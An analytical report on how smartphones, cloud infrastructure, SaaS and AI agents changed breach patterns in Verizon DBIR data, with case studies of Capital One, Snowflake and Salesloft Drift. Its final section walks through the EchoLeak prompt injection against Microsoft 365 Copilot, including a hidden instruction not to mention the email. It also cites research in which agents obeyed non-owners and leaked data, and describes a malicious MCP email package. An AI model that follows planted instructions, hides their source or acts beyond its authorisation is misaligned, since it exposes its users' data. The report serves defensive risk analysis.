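Phones eventually affected the breach mix by giving attackers another way to reach and deceive employees. In the 2026 edition, 41% of the breaches that Verizon classed as social engineering involved a channel other than email. That is roughly 1,600 breaches, or 7% of the dataset. Phones account for fewer than that, because the non-email channels also include social media and malicious web pages.

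Email filters don't stop text messages or calls. In a year, the median large organisation had 48 text-message phishing campaigns detected on the mobile devices it manages, and the median small one had 12. Employers have no such count for the personal phones that many people also use for work.

Some attackers combine several channels. In one common sequence, they sign an employee up for floods of spam to create an apparent emergency. Then one of them poses as the IT help desk on Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat service, and offers to fix the problem if the employee shares control of their computer. The attacker needs no malware for this step, because the remote-access tool is often part of the operating system. Pretexting by telephone works in much the same way, and it works as easily on a landline as on a smartphone.

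Verizon also has some evidence that these approaches work better than email, from tests in which companies send their own staff fake phishing messages. The median click rate was 1.4% in email tests and close to 2% in tests that used text messages, voice calls or emails asking the recipient to ring a number. Verizon puts the relative difference at 40%.

The email figure comes from 8,395 campaigns and the phone figure from only 35, because Verizon struggled to find companies that run phone tests. The usual 95% range for a median of 35 values runs from about the 12th-lowest to the 24th-lowest, so chance alone could explain the gap if the 12th-lowest phone campaign had a click rate of 1.4% or less. The companies that run phone tests may also be unusual, and their employees have probably had less practice at spotting fake calls than fake emails. Verizon hopes to collect more phone tests for its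 2027 edition.

Few breaches affect the phones themselves. User devices were among the affected assets in 5% of the 2026 edition's breaches where the asset was known, down from 8% a year earlier. The share for phones is smaller still, because the category also covers laptops, desktops and tablets. When a caller talks an employee into giving up a password, VERIS records the affected asset as a person. A forecaster who watched only the device figures would therefore have missed how smartphones changed breaches.

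### The lesson for agents

The number of malware samples was a poor guide to breaches because criminals could easily produce more samples without infecting more phones. McNamee listed eight steps for hiding malicious code in a legitimate Android app, all of which an attacker could automate, so a single gang could generate thousands of samples. Alcatel-Lucent's sample count grew by 161% in 2014, while infections grew by 25% and phones stayed rare in Verizon's breach records. Counts of prompt injection examples or malicious add-ons for agents have the same weakness. These counts are easy to collect, but they can rise sharply while the number of victims hardly changes.

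Georgia Tech's 2011 report gave an early clue to how phones would matter. It described Zeus-in-the-Mobile, malware that intercepted the text messages banks sent to confirm a customer's identity. Criminals combined it with phishing, and they wanted the phone because it could be used to confirm its owner's identity.

Phones are only one case, though, and agents differ from them. Phone makers isolated apps from one another, and according to Lookout, little company data had reached phones by 2015. Companies deploy agents to connect their email, files and customer records, so an intruder who takes over an agent may get much more than one who infected a phone in 2014. The effort of learning a new attack is the explanation that carries over best to agents. Many attackers will have little reason to learn how to attack an agent while a known software flaw or a phone call still gets them in.

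## How cloud infrastructure changed breaches

Cloud infrastructure is computing power and storage that an organisation rents from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google and sets up itself. Amazon began selling both in 2006. Cloud infrastructure is a closer comparison for AI agents than smartphones are, because companies moved large amounts of valuable data into it and had to decide, one setting at a time, who and what could reach that data.

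### Fear of the neighbours

The early worry about cloud infrastructure was that one customer could attack another. A provider runs many customers' virtual machines (computers imitated in software) on one physical machine, and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. A hostile customer who got past the hypervisor could read another customer's data without attacking that customer directly. In 2009, the computer scientist Thomas Ristenpart and three colleagues tested part of this idea on Amazon's rented servers. By spending a few dollars on virtual machines, they could get a 40% chance of sharing hardware with a chosen target. They could then pick up hints about the target, such as how busy it was.

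VERIS has one code for breaking out of a hypervisor and another for reaching another customer's systems on shared infrastructure, but analysts seem to have rarely used either. Verizon's *2020 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2020) sorts 1,361 hacking breaches by the channel the attacker used. The named channels are web applications, backdoors, desktop-sharing software, command shells and physical access, so any attacks between customers are counted under "Other".

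Researchers have sometimes broken through the separation between cloud customers. In 2021 the security company Wiz found a way into other customers' databases in Cosmos DB, a Microsoft cloud service. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had no sign that anyone else had used it. Victims of a real attack like this might not notice it, because the provider holds most of the relevant logs, so there could be more such attacks than are recorded. Even so, attackers had much easier ways to get at data in the cloud.

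### The share of breaches in the cloud

Verizon's 2020 Data Breach Investigations Report, which covers November 2018 to October 2019, found cloud assets in about 24% of breaches and equipment on the victim's premises in 70%. Most of these cloud breaches probably had little to do with rented infrastructure. An email or web application server was involved in 73% of them and stolen credentials in 77%, so the typical case may well have been an intruder logging in to a company's online email. In the other 27%, or about 6.5% of all breaches, the cloud asset was something else, such as a database. That share is only a rough guide to breaches of rented infrastructure, since web applications often run on rented servers too.

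A year later, cloud assets had overtaken on-premises ones, according to Verizon's *2021 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2021). But for every case known to involve the cloud, there were ten in which the analysts did not know where the asset was. If there were fewer on-premises cases than cloud cases, known cloud cases made up only 8% to 9% of the total. The two editions therefore do not show a rise from 24% to more than half.

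Errors are better evidence of what cloud infrastructure did to the mix, because Verizon could trace many of them to one kind of mistake.

### Storage left open

Companies store cloud files in containers that Amazon calls buckets. A bucket's settings determine who can read it, and an administrator can accidentally open it to the internet. Anyone who finds the address can then download the contents without a password. VERIS classifies the administrator's mistake as misconfiguration, a kind of error.

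In 2015, misconfiguration accounted for less than 10% of breaches in Verizon's errors category, and most of the rest involved documents sent to the wrong person. Verizon's *2022 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2022) shows the two errors at about the same level. It dates the rise in misconfiguration to 2018 and attributes it largely to cloud data stores that customers set up without proper access controls. In the 2020 edition, misconfiguration's share of all breaches rose by almost five percentage points.

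The figures below cover every kind of error, including misdirected letters. The 2022 count is the published share multiplied by the total.

| DBIR edition | All breaches | Breaches involving error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,950 | 883 | 22% |
| 2021 | 5,258 | 905 | 17% |
| 2022 | 5,212 | about 730 | 14% |

The change looks far bigger when measured in records rather than breaches, since one open database can hold millions of records. PortSwigger's *Leaky buckets, phishing, and malware take center stage in latest data breach* (2019) reports that misconfigured cloud file storage exposed more than 60 million records in the 2019 edition's data. IBM blamed configuration errors for 70% of all compromised records, according to *IBM* in The Trusted Professional, an accountants' society publication. Verizon's figure for errors of all kinds, as a share of breaches, was less than a third of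 that. One badly configured agent could also expose many records at once, so a forecast about agents should specify whether it concerns breaches or records.

### Researchers who went looking

Part of the rise came from people searching for open data stores. According to IBM, a researcher in 2015 used Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, to find cloud databases that anyone could read. Others copied the method. Checking a server could be as simple as typing its address into a browser, and both researchers and criminals could automate the search with free scripts.

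By the 2020 edition, security researchers had become the most common discoverers of error breaches, and Verizon found they were more than six times as likely to be the discoverer as in the previous year. That multiple is imprecise because only 95 error breaches in the edition had a known discovery method, but other evidence also suggests that researchers played a leading role. *Researchers Play Leading Role in Detecting Cloud Misconfiguration* (Sheridan, 2021) reported that independent researchers discovered 62% of the 121 publicly reported cloud exposures from 2020 that analysts at the security company Rapid7 identified.

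An open store can also become a breach when a researcher finds it, because opening the files to see whose they are seems to count as unauthorised access. In the 2022 edition, 708 of the 715 incidents in the errors category counted as breaches. An open store that nobody visits isn't counted. Suppose 1,000 stores are open in each of two years, and researchers find 50 in the first year and 150 in the second. Recorded breaches would triple even though administrators made no more mistakes.

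Gabe Bassett, one of the DBIR's authors, told IT Security Guru (*Unsecured cloud storage allows attacks according to Verizon data breach report*, 2020) that he thought companies were reporting more errors rather than making more. Relabelling may also have contributed, as Verizon suspected that analysts had started to code some cases as misconfiguration that they would once have coded as "publishing error", meaning that someone put a private document online.

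The number of open data stores very likely grew, because companies were putting much more data in the cloud. But the breach records cannot be used to separate that growth from the effect of extra searching. The same problem will arise if researchers start scanning the internet for badly configured agents.

### Leaked keys

Software that uses cloud services proves its identity with an access key, a string of characters that works like a password. Developers sometimes leave these keys in their code. The US Federal Trade Commission described two resulting thefts from the ride-hailing company Uber. In 2014 an intruder used an Amazon Web Services key that an Uber engineer had posted publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The key gave full administrative access to Uber's Amazon storage. In 2016 attackers found another key in Uber's private code on GitHub and copied files that included the names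 and licence numbers of about 600,000 US drivers.

An analyst would normally record both thefts as credential abuse, a category that existed long before cloud infrastructure. The cloud therefore added to this category too, but its effect is much harder to see there than in the errors category. Verizon's 2025 edition put the median time to fix a secret leaked on GitHub at 94 days, which gives intruders plenty of time to find it.

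### Capital One, step by step

The theft from the US bank Capital One in 2019 involved a wrong setting, a set of credentials and an overly broad permission. The FBI described the intruder's commands in a criminal complaint filed in Seattle that July. With some technical background added, the attack went as follows:

1. Capital One ran a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website, on a server it rented from AWS. A mistake in the configuration let an outsider send commands through the firewall to the server, which carried them out.
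2. A rented AWS server can request temporary credentials from an internal address that outsiders cannot reach. The intruder made the firewall server request them and pass back the answer.
3. The credentials belonged to a role, meaning an identity for software, that the bank had assigned to the firewall. This role had permission to list the bank's storage buckets and read many of them. A firewall had no obvious need to do that, and the role did not normally use the listing command.
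4. The intruder used the role to copy the data out. A file that she later posted on GitHub contained the commands and a list of more than 700 buckets.

Capital One said the data covered about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, most of them credit card customers and applicants. It included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers. The bank had encrypted its data, but the intruder's access also let her decrypt it. She copied the data in March, and the bank learned of it on 17 July, when a stranger emailed to say that its data seemed to be on GitHub.

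The intruder, Paige Thompson, was a former Amazon engineer, but she did not need to break the separation between Amazon's customers. Prosecutors said she had built a tool to scan for AWS customers with similar mistakes and had taken data from more than 30 organisations. A jury convicted her in 2022. The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined Capital One $80 million in 2020 after finding that it had failed to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud around 2015.

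The excessive permission did the most damage. If the role had been limited to the firewall's own work, the same intruder would have got into one server and found little to take. But the DBIR's initial access figures have no separate category for permissions. An analyst would record the first step, an exploited misconfiguration, and might also record the use of stolen credentials. A forecaster would need another source to estimate how much harm excessive permissions do, whether for cloud servers or for agents.

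### Safer defaults

Amazon's buckets were already private when created, but customers opened them through a confusing set of permissions. In November 2018 Amazon added a setting that blocks public access regardless of the other settings, and in April 2023 it made this the default for all new buckets. In response to attacks like the one on Capital One, Amazon released a new version of its credential service in November 2019. The new version is much harder to trick through a misconfigured firewall, but customers could keep using the old one.

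Early figures seemed to show the override working. According to Mission Critical's *DivvyCloud Releases 2020 Cloud Misconfigurations Report*, misconfigured Amazon buckets fell by 45% between 2018 and 2019, while cases involving Elasticsearch, a search database that many customers run themselves, nearly tripled. Elasticsearch did not turn on its security features by default until 2022. DivvyCloud's *2020 Cloud Misconfigurations Report* counted 81 breaches from cloud misconfiguration in 2018 and 115 in 2019. DivvyCloud sold cloud security software and relied on public reports.

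If the next count is comparable, the improvement did not last. Open AWS buckets made up 25% of the 121 cases in Rapid7's *2021 Cloud Misconfigurations Report* (2021), and Elasticsearch servers made up 21%. The annual counts below are estimated from the published percentages and rates of change.

| Type of store | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon buckets | about 20 | about 11 | about 30 |
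| Elasticsearch | about 10 | about 29 | about 25 |
| All reported cases | 81 | 115 | 121 |

Rapid7 had bought DivvyCloud in the meantime and may have counted differently. With so few cases, one busy researcher could also cause a swing of this size. The override was also still optional in 2020, and buckets opened years earlier stayed open until someone changed them.

Verizon's figures give limited support to the view that safer defaults reduced breaches involving error. Between the 2020 and 2021 editions, their share of all breaches fell from 22% to 17%, but their number rose slightly, so the share fell because other breaches grew faster. Between the 2021 and 2022 editions, the total number of breaches barely changed and the number involving error fell by about a fifth. Safer defaults may have contributed, but Verizon also reported that researchers accounted for a smaller share of discoveries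 than the year before, which could have lowered the count by itself. It praised the providers' efforts but said that the errors persisted. Later editions don't settle the question because changes in who contributed data caused large swings in the errors category.

Established companies may have had more trouble securing the cloud than new ones. DivvyCloud found that 68% of the companies breached through cloud misconfiguration in 2018 and 2019 were founded before 2010, and only 6.6% in 2015 or later. It concluded that older companies found the cloud harder to secure than companies that had started there. The figures don't establish this, because DivvyCloud did not say what share of all cloud customers were founded before 2010. Older companies also tend to be larger, so they have more data to lose and get more press attention.

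### Permissions that stay wrong

Safer defaults do little for permissions, because no provider can know in advance what each account needs. Verizon's report of slow repairs in suppliers' cloud accounts uses data from a partner that monitors those accounts from the inside. Verizon used survival analysis, a method from medical research, to track what share of 354 findings remained open over time. It took almost eight months for half of them to be fixed. Repairs then slowed, and nearly half were still unfixed at the end. Only 31% of the organisations had fixed everything.

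Organisations were quicker to fix missing or badly configured multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. They fixed half of those 7,513 findings in about a month, though about 32% remained open in the long run. Anyone can check whether a second login step is on, but judging whether a permission is excessive requires knowing what the account does. Cloud services offer so many fine-grained permissions that Verizon considers this judgement almost impossible under normal time pressure.

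The eight-month figure is imprecise. With 354 findings, the usual margin of error on a share near 50% is about five percentage points. The curve is so flat at that level that a five-point shift could move the halfway mark by months, or mean that organisations never reach it. The figure also combines passwords with excessive permissions, which are harder to fix and so probably last longer.

A well-known attack seems to speed up the adoption of multifactor authentication. In another dataset, 37% of organisations had an administrator account without it on a cloud infrastructure service. The share was 14% on Snowflake, a data storage service whose customers had suffered a highly publicised series of thefts.

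If organisations treat agents' permissions the way these suppliers treated their accounts, about half of the problems a scan finds in December 2026 will remain in August 2027.

### The delay between adoption and breaches

The cloud took three or four years to change the mix of breaches, if broad adoption is dated to 2014. That year, 19% of EU firms with at least ten employees paid for some kind of cloud service, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. That is close to the 18% of American firms that the Census Bureau found using AI around the end of 2025. Verizon's 2020 DBIR dates the rise in misconfiguration to 2017, and its 2022 DBIR dates it to 2018. The DBIR covering those breaches came out several months after they happened. Capital One took about as long, with roughly four years between its move to the cloud and the theft.

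Both ends of this estimate are uncertain. Eurostat's figure includes online email, so fewer than 19% of firms were renting infrastructure in 2014. Large companies, which hold the most data, had started earlier. Dating adoption to 2012 would make the delay five or six years.

If AI agents follow the same three- or four-year delay, counted from the end of 2025, their effect would become visible in the 2029 or 2030 edition of the DBIR. It might appear sooner, because part of the cloud's delay arose from the fact that open databases could sit unnoticed until researchers began searching for them in about 2015. Researchers and criminals were already probing AI systems when companies began to deploy agents. However, the 18% includes firms that use AI of any kind, and many of them have not yet given an agent access to anything worth stealing.

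## How online business software changed breaches

Companies also moved their email, customer records and files into software as a service (SaaS), which is business software that the supplier runs and customers use over the internet, such as Google Workspace or Salesforce. The supplier does most of the setup, and the customer mainly decides who gets an account and which other software may connect to the service. AI agents need accounts and connections too, so the history of SaaS breaches is a close precedent for breaches involving agents.

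### The login and the token

When a company kept its mail server in its own building, an outsider with an employee's password often had to get onto the company's network before they could use it. An online mailbox has a login page that anyone can open, so anyone with the right password can get in. For data held in SaaS, the login replaced the company network as the barrier to outsiders. Many companies strengthened it with multifactor authentication and single sign-on, which sends staff through one company-controlled login to reach many services.

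Connections between services do not go through that login each time. Suppose a sales team wants its website chat tool to save conversations in Salesforce:

1. An administrator signs in to Salesforce and approves the chat tool's request for access.
2. Salesforce gives the tool's supplier an access token, which expires fairly soon, and usually a refresh token, which the supplier can exchange for new access tokens.
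3. The supplier stores both and uses them to read and write records, with nobody logging in again.

The administrator passes the password and multifactor checks only once, in the first step. A thief who copies the refresh token, sometimes along with one of the tool's own keys, can then do whatever the tool could do until someone revokes the token. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) notes that such tokens can give lasting access without a stolen password or a way around multifactor authentication.

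### Stolen webmail passwords and payment fraud

Cloud breaches in Verizon's 2020 data suggest that criminals first used the login page to get into email accounts. One way to make money from a mailbox is business email compromise, a fraud in which the criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment. An intruder who can read the mail can wait until an invoice is due, then reply in the existing conversation with new bank details. Verizon's 2026 edition still describes criminals reusing old email chains this way.

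This fraud pays well and needs no malware. In its 2024 Data Breach Investigations Report, Verizon found that pretexting, most of which ended in business email compromise, accounted for about a quarter of financially motivated attacks two years in a row. The median payment in complaints to the FBI was around $50,000. People who lose small sums probably complain less often, so the true median may be lower.

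Breach figures include only some payment fraud, because a criminal who gets paid by writing from a lookalike address has taken no data. The 2026 edition lists 5,302 social engineering incidents but 3,814 breaches, and such frauds probably explain part of the difference.

The DBIR counts simple break-ins to online accounts as Basic Web Application Attacks, a category Verizon has largely equated with unauthorised access to cloud email and collaboration accounts. These attacks made up 9% of breaches in the 2024 edition and 10% in the 2026 edition. Their number more than doubled, from roughly 1,000 to 2,281, but so did the total number of breaches. A criminal who uses a compromised email account for fraud has to read each victim's mail and write a convincing reply, so the work grows with the number of victims.

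### Snowflake: one method, many customers

In 2024 a criminal group stole data from many customers of Snowflake, the data storage service, without breaking into Snowflake's own systems. It used passwords collected by infostealers, malware that copies the passwords saved on a computer and sends them to criminals, who often sell them. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports Mandiant's finding that the infected machines did not belong to Snowflake. The accounts also lacked multifactor authentication, according to *UNC5537*, the entry on the group in Malpedia, a malware reference site.

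The usual count of 165 victims is a count of organisations warned of possible exposure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted*. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* names the bank Santander and the ticket seller Ticketmaster among them. The group demanded money from its victims, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, puts its proceeds at more than $2 million. That is about $12,000 for each of the 165 organisations, much less than the median payment fraud, but the group could repeat the same login and export steps for every customer.

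Employers had little chance of cleaning up the infected computers that the passwords came from. In a separate study of infostealer records, Verizon found that no company managed 46% of the infected computers holding company logins, and that these machines held both personal and work passwords. Some passwords had also stayed valid for a long time. Mandiant traced one of the infections behind the Snowflake thefts to November 2020, more than three years before the group used the stolen logins.

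Multifactor authentication would have stopped most of these logins. Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams, kept data in Snowflake. In an undated statement on its public security page, the Clari/Salesloft *Trust Center*, it said that its staff reached Snowflake through single sign-on with multifactor authentication and that nobody had compromised its accounts. About a year later, an intruder stole customers' data through Salesloft by a method that this protection did not cover.

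### Salesloft Drift, step by step

Salesloft had bought Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites, in 2024. Customers typically linked it to their other systems, The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted, so that it could keep track of conversations with potential buyers. Salesloft and Google published the main accounts of what followed:

1. **March to June 2025.** The intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. Mandiant, which Salesloft hired, dates the start to 22 March. It found that the intruder had used personal access tokens, which are GitHub keys that work in place of a password, and had copied secrets that the software needed to run.
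2. **Drift's servers.** The intruder then entered Drift's systems on AWS and took the OAuth tokens that let Drift into its customers' other services.
3. **8 to 18 August.** With those tokens, the intruder queried many customers' Salesforce systems. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, reproduce some of the commands. The intruder first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported records. One query asked for up to 10,000 support cases.
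4. **The search for more keys.** The intruder looked through the exported data for AWS keys, passwords and Snowflake tokens. Support cases were a sensible place to look, since people sometimes paste passwords into them when asking for help.
5. **9 August.** Using tokens from a separate product, Drift Email, the intruder also read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.
6. **20 August.** Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens.

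The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. As with Snowflake, that figure is not a count of confirmed thefts. How the attack began is unclear. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or from there into AWS. Mandiant's later summary mentions the personal access tokens, but not how the intruder obtained them.

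*The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), by the security company SpecterOps, traces the damage to two dependencies. Salesloft kept its software deployment secrets in GitHub, so anyone who controlled the GitHub account could reach AWS. Salesloft also stored customers' tokens in AWS, which meant that control of AWS gave access to those customers' Salesforce data. SpecterOps suspects that most customers had seen Drift only as an approved Salesforce application and had never thought of Salesloft's cloud as part of their own defences.

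Drift was an AI product, but neither Google nor Salesloft describes any misuse of its model. The intruder did not need to trick the chatbot, because the tokens worked without it. An ordinary contact form with the same ongoing access to Salesforce would have exposed the same records. A tally of "AI breaches" could therefore include 700 organisations or none, depending on whether it counts all breaches of AI products or only attacks that exploit AI.

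Each company's exposure depended on what it had connected to Drift. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift without a direct link to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Its Secureworks business had shut down its Drift installation in April, four months before the thefts. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce data was untouched but that one mailbox had been exposed through Drift Email.

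Verizon had come close to predicting the campaign. In its 2025 report, published that April, it warned that the next mass leak from a supplier's platform could come from authentication tokens. It based this on more than 440,000 keys and other secrets found in public code. By then the intruder had been in Salesloft's GitHub account for about a month. Verizon identified the right kind of key but gave no date or probability, so its warning is weak evidence of how well anyone could have forecast the number of victims.

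### Gainsight and earlier token thefts

In November 2025 Salesforce revoked the tokens of applications published by Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships, after noticing unusual activity through them. Google said it knew of more than 200 Salesforce customer systems that might be affected. A group calling itself ShinyHunters claimed to have broken into Gainsight with secrets from the Drift campaign. The claim is plausible because Gainsight was among the affected Drift customers, though criminals have reasons to exaggerate. If it is true, the thieves' search for keys in August gave them access to a second supplier.

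In April 2022 GitHub reported a similar theft, in which someone used tokens stolen from two suppliers, Heroku and Travis CI, to download private data from dozens of organisations. The current version of the OAuth standard dates from 2012, about ten years before that case and almost 13 before Drift. The equivalent delay for cloud infrastructure was three or four years. Much of the difference is probably because attackers had little need for tokens while they could get into most accounts with just a password.

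### How Verizon counts suppliers

Verizon introduced its measure of third-party involvement in the 2024 edition. A breach counts if a supplier's product, systems or access played a part, and there are three types of relationship:

| Supplier's role | How the intruder gets in | Where the stolen data was | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes software the victim runs | A flaw in the product, or a back door hidden in an update | With the victim | SolarWinds, whose updates carried a back door |
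| Hosts the victim's data | The supplier's own systems, or the victim's account there | With the supplier | Snowflake |
| Has a connection into the victim's systems | The supplier's systems or credentials | With the victim | The US retailer Target in 2013, through a heating and air-conditioning contractor |

A breach can involve more than one supplier. Verizon treats Drift as a connected supplier that lost its customers' tokens. The intruder then used those tokens to take data from Salesforce, the supplier hosting it.

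Verizon's measure rose from 9% of breaches in the year before the 2024 edition to 15% in that edition, 30% in 2025 and 48% in 2026. These figures cover more than connected services, because Verizon also counts breaches in which an intruder exploited a flaw in a supplier's product, even if the supplier never held any of the victim's data.

Verizon acknowledged that this was the controversial part of the definition. It argued that software makers may lack the incentive to fix their products properly, and that customers could avoid some breaches by choosing suppliers with better records. This is reasonable, but customers often share the blame. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in their systems that were listed in KEV, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. A breach still counts as third-party involvement if the intruder used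 a flaw that the software maker had released a fix for months earlier.

Subtracting the share of breaches with an exploited flaw from the third-party share gives a rough minimum for the share that involved a supplier in some other way. It is a minimum because the subtraction assumes that every exploited flaw was in a supplier's product, but some must have been in software that victims wrote themselves.

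| DBIR edition | Third-party involvement | Exploited flaw at any point | Supplier involved, no exploited flaw (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| 2025 | 30% | 18% | 12% |
| 2026 | 48% | 32% | 16% |

Between the 2024 and 2026 editions, the series rose by 33 points, of which exploited flaws could account for as many as 22. The minimum in the last column still tripled, and in 2026 it amounts to about 3,600 breaches. The columns use slightly different sets of breaches, so a difference of a point or two is not meaningful.

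Single campaigns also have a large effect on the series. For the 2024 edition, Verizon identified 1,567 breach notifications linked to a flaw in MOVEit, a file transfer program. That edition's 15% represents about 1,600 breaches, so MOVEit probably accounted for much of it. Verizon's bulk collection from extortion campaigns would have had a similar effect on the 2026 figure.

### More connections than anyone was tracking

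Companies connected their services faster than they built ways to track the connections, and one compromise could now reach many victims. The response to the Drift thefts suggests how far the tracking had fallen behind. Salesloft first said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were not affected. On 28 August, two days after publishing its account of the thefts, Google extended its warning to every token stored in or connected to Drift.

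Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with keys that they managed themselves. They had to look up the connected services in Drift's settings and then revoke each key in the other service. Elastic received no notice that it was affected and found the exposed mailbox through its own checks. Sophos also asked the suppliers that handled data on its behalf whether Drift had affected them. On 3 September it was still waiting for an answer from one of the three it listed.

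The number of connections has kept growing since. Between February and May 2026, Clari/Salesloft announced three more suppliers that would process data for its services, including a chatbot company. Each is another place where an intruder might find customers' data.

Salesforce customers might have blocked many of the August thefts by accepting Drift's token only from a published list of internet addresses. All genuine Drift traffic came from those addresses, whereas Google traced much of the malicious traffic to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. This control is fairly simple, but it would not stop an intruder working from inside the supplier's own systems, and customers can use it only if they know the connection exists.

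These campaigns make yearly shares harder to forecast, because the share for credential abuse in any one edition depends partly on whether intruders compromise a widely connected supplier in the twelve months it covers. As an extreme case, suppose that all 700 organisations in the Drift campaign were in the 2026 edition's sample with credential abuse as the first step. Removing them would cut credential abuse from about 2,600 breaches to 1,900, and its share from 13% to about 10%. The same calculation for Snowflake's 165 organisations lowers the 2025 share of 22% by only about one percentage point. Verizon has not published how many victims of either campaign it included. Most of the known Gainsight activity came after 31 October 2025, so it should count towards the 2027 edition.

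## Breaches through an organisation's own agents

A deployed agent holds accounts and keys, as Drift did, but it also reads text from outside the organisation and decides what to do next. Outsiders can attack through an agent by planting instructions in what it reads, gaining access to its accounts, or tampering with the software it relies on. An agent can also do damage with no outsider involved. The documented cases include demonstrations, laboratory tests and thefts in which nobody deceived an AI model, so a forecaster has to check whether anyone lost data in each case.

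### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's request and the documents it is working on as a single run of text, and does not reliably tell them apart. An agent asked to summarise an employee's email may also carry out a request in a stranger's message. If the agent can send data out, the stranger may receive anything the employee can see.

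The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, which in outline had four steps:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like an ordinary business request. Because it seems to address a person, it gets past the filter that Microsoft had built to catch instructions aimed at Copilot.
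2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files, and picks up the attacker's email along with confidential documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions in the email and writes some of the confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically. The request passes through a Microsoft service on the approved list and delivers the details to the attacker.

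The employee clicked on nothing and saw at most a broken image. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so nothing in the answer indicated where the problem came from.

Nobody is known to have lost data this way. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published the details that June, and reported no known exploitation against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a commercial AI system. The technique did work against the real product, but only Aim Security is known to have used it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, but these scores measure how bad an attack could be, not how many attacks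 occurred.

"No known exploitation" is weaker evidence for some agents than for others. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a similar attack, Shadowleak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and can read a connected Gmail account. The data left from the supplier's servers, so a company could not use its own logs to confirm or rule out a theft and would need the supplier's help. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak carries more weight than a customer's would, because Microsoft ran the service that relayed the data.

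If a criminal had used EchoLeak, an analyst would probably have recorded the breach as an exploited software flaw, because EchoLeak has an identifier in the public CVE list. Flaws in most companies' home-built agents will never be listed there. The same attack on one of those agents might be recorded as some other kind of hacking, or as phishing if responders found a suspicious email and looked no further.

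Who runs the agent also affects how long a flaw stays open. Many organisations are slow to install fixes, but Copilot's customers had nothing to install, so Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for all of them at about the same time. Agents run by a large supplier should therefore lead to fewer breaches through known flaws than software that customers have to patch themselves.

### The agent's accounts and keys

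An intruder can steal an agent's key and use it directly, or persuade the agent to use the key on the intruder's behalf.

Salesloft Drift is the clearest case of theft, and the intruder took real data. An analyst would record it as credential abuse with third-party involvement, and the record would not show that the tokens used belonged to an AI product.

The evidence for persuasion comes from research. In the 2026 study *Agents of Chaos*, 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to misuse autonomous agents that had email, chat, file storage and a command line. They described 11 cases, including agents that obeyed people who were not their owners and agents that disclosed sensitive information. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) classed seven of the cases as failures of identity or authorisation, in which an agent did something that no authorised person had asked for. Two more involved agents using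 up resources. The researchers were looking for failures in an environment set up for the purpose, and no company lost data, so seven in 11 is not an estimate of how often real agents fail this way.

Persuading an agent resembles pretexting by telephone, but VERIS's social category doesn't fit because the target is software rather than a person. The persuader may also be a real employee who gets an agent to open files they could not open directly. An analyst would probably call that misuse, and the DBIR excludes insider misuse from its initial access figures.

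In either version, the damage depends on what the agent's account can reach, as it did with Capital One's firewall. An agent is more likely than a firewall to have a legitimate need for broad access, so unnecessary permissions are harder to spot.

### Tampered tools and packages

Agents act through tools, many of which connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A small program called an MCP server lets an agent use a service such as email. Developers often download these programs from public registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python.

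In 2025 someone published an MCP server on npm under the name postmark-mcp. Postmark is a real email delivery company, and its *Security Alert* says it had nothing to do with the package. The publisher released 15 harmless versions and then, in version 1.0.16, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside server. The tool still sent emails as requested, so an agent using it had no sign that anything was wrong.

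This time the attacker did take data. Postmark described the package as stealing users' emails, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that it sent out email data from that version onwards. The number of victims is much less certain. Koi, the security firm that discovered the change, wrote of thousands upon thousands of stolen emails, while The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* gives a rate of 1,500 downloads a week. Downloads can overstate the number of victims, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly and users who stayed on an older version lost nothing.

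Koi complained that agents' tools had no review process and no isolation, two protections that helped to keep malicious phone apps in check. The phone precedent is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Isolation would also protect less against malicious tools than against malicious phone apps, because an email tool, for example, needs access to the emails to work.

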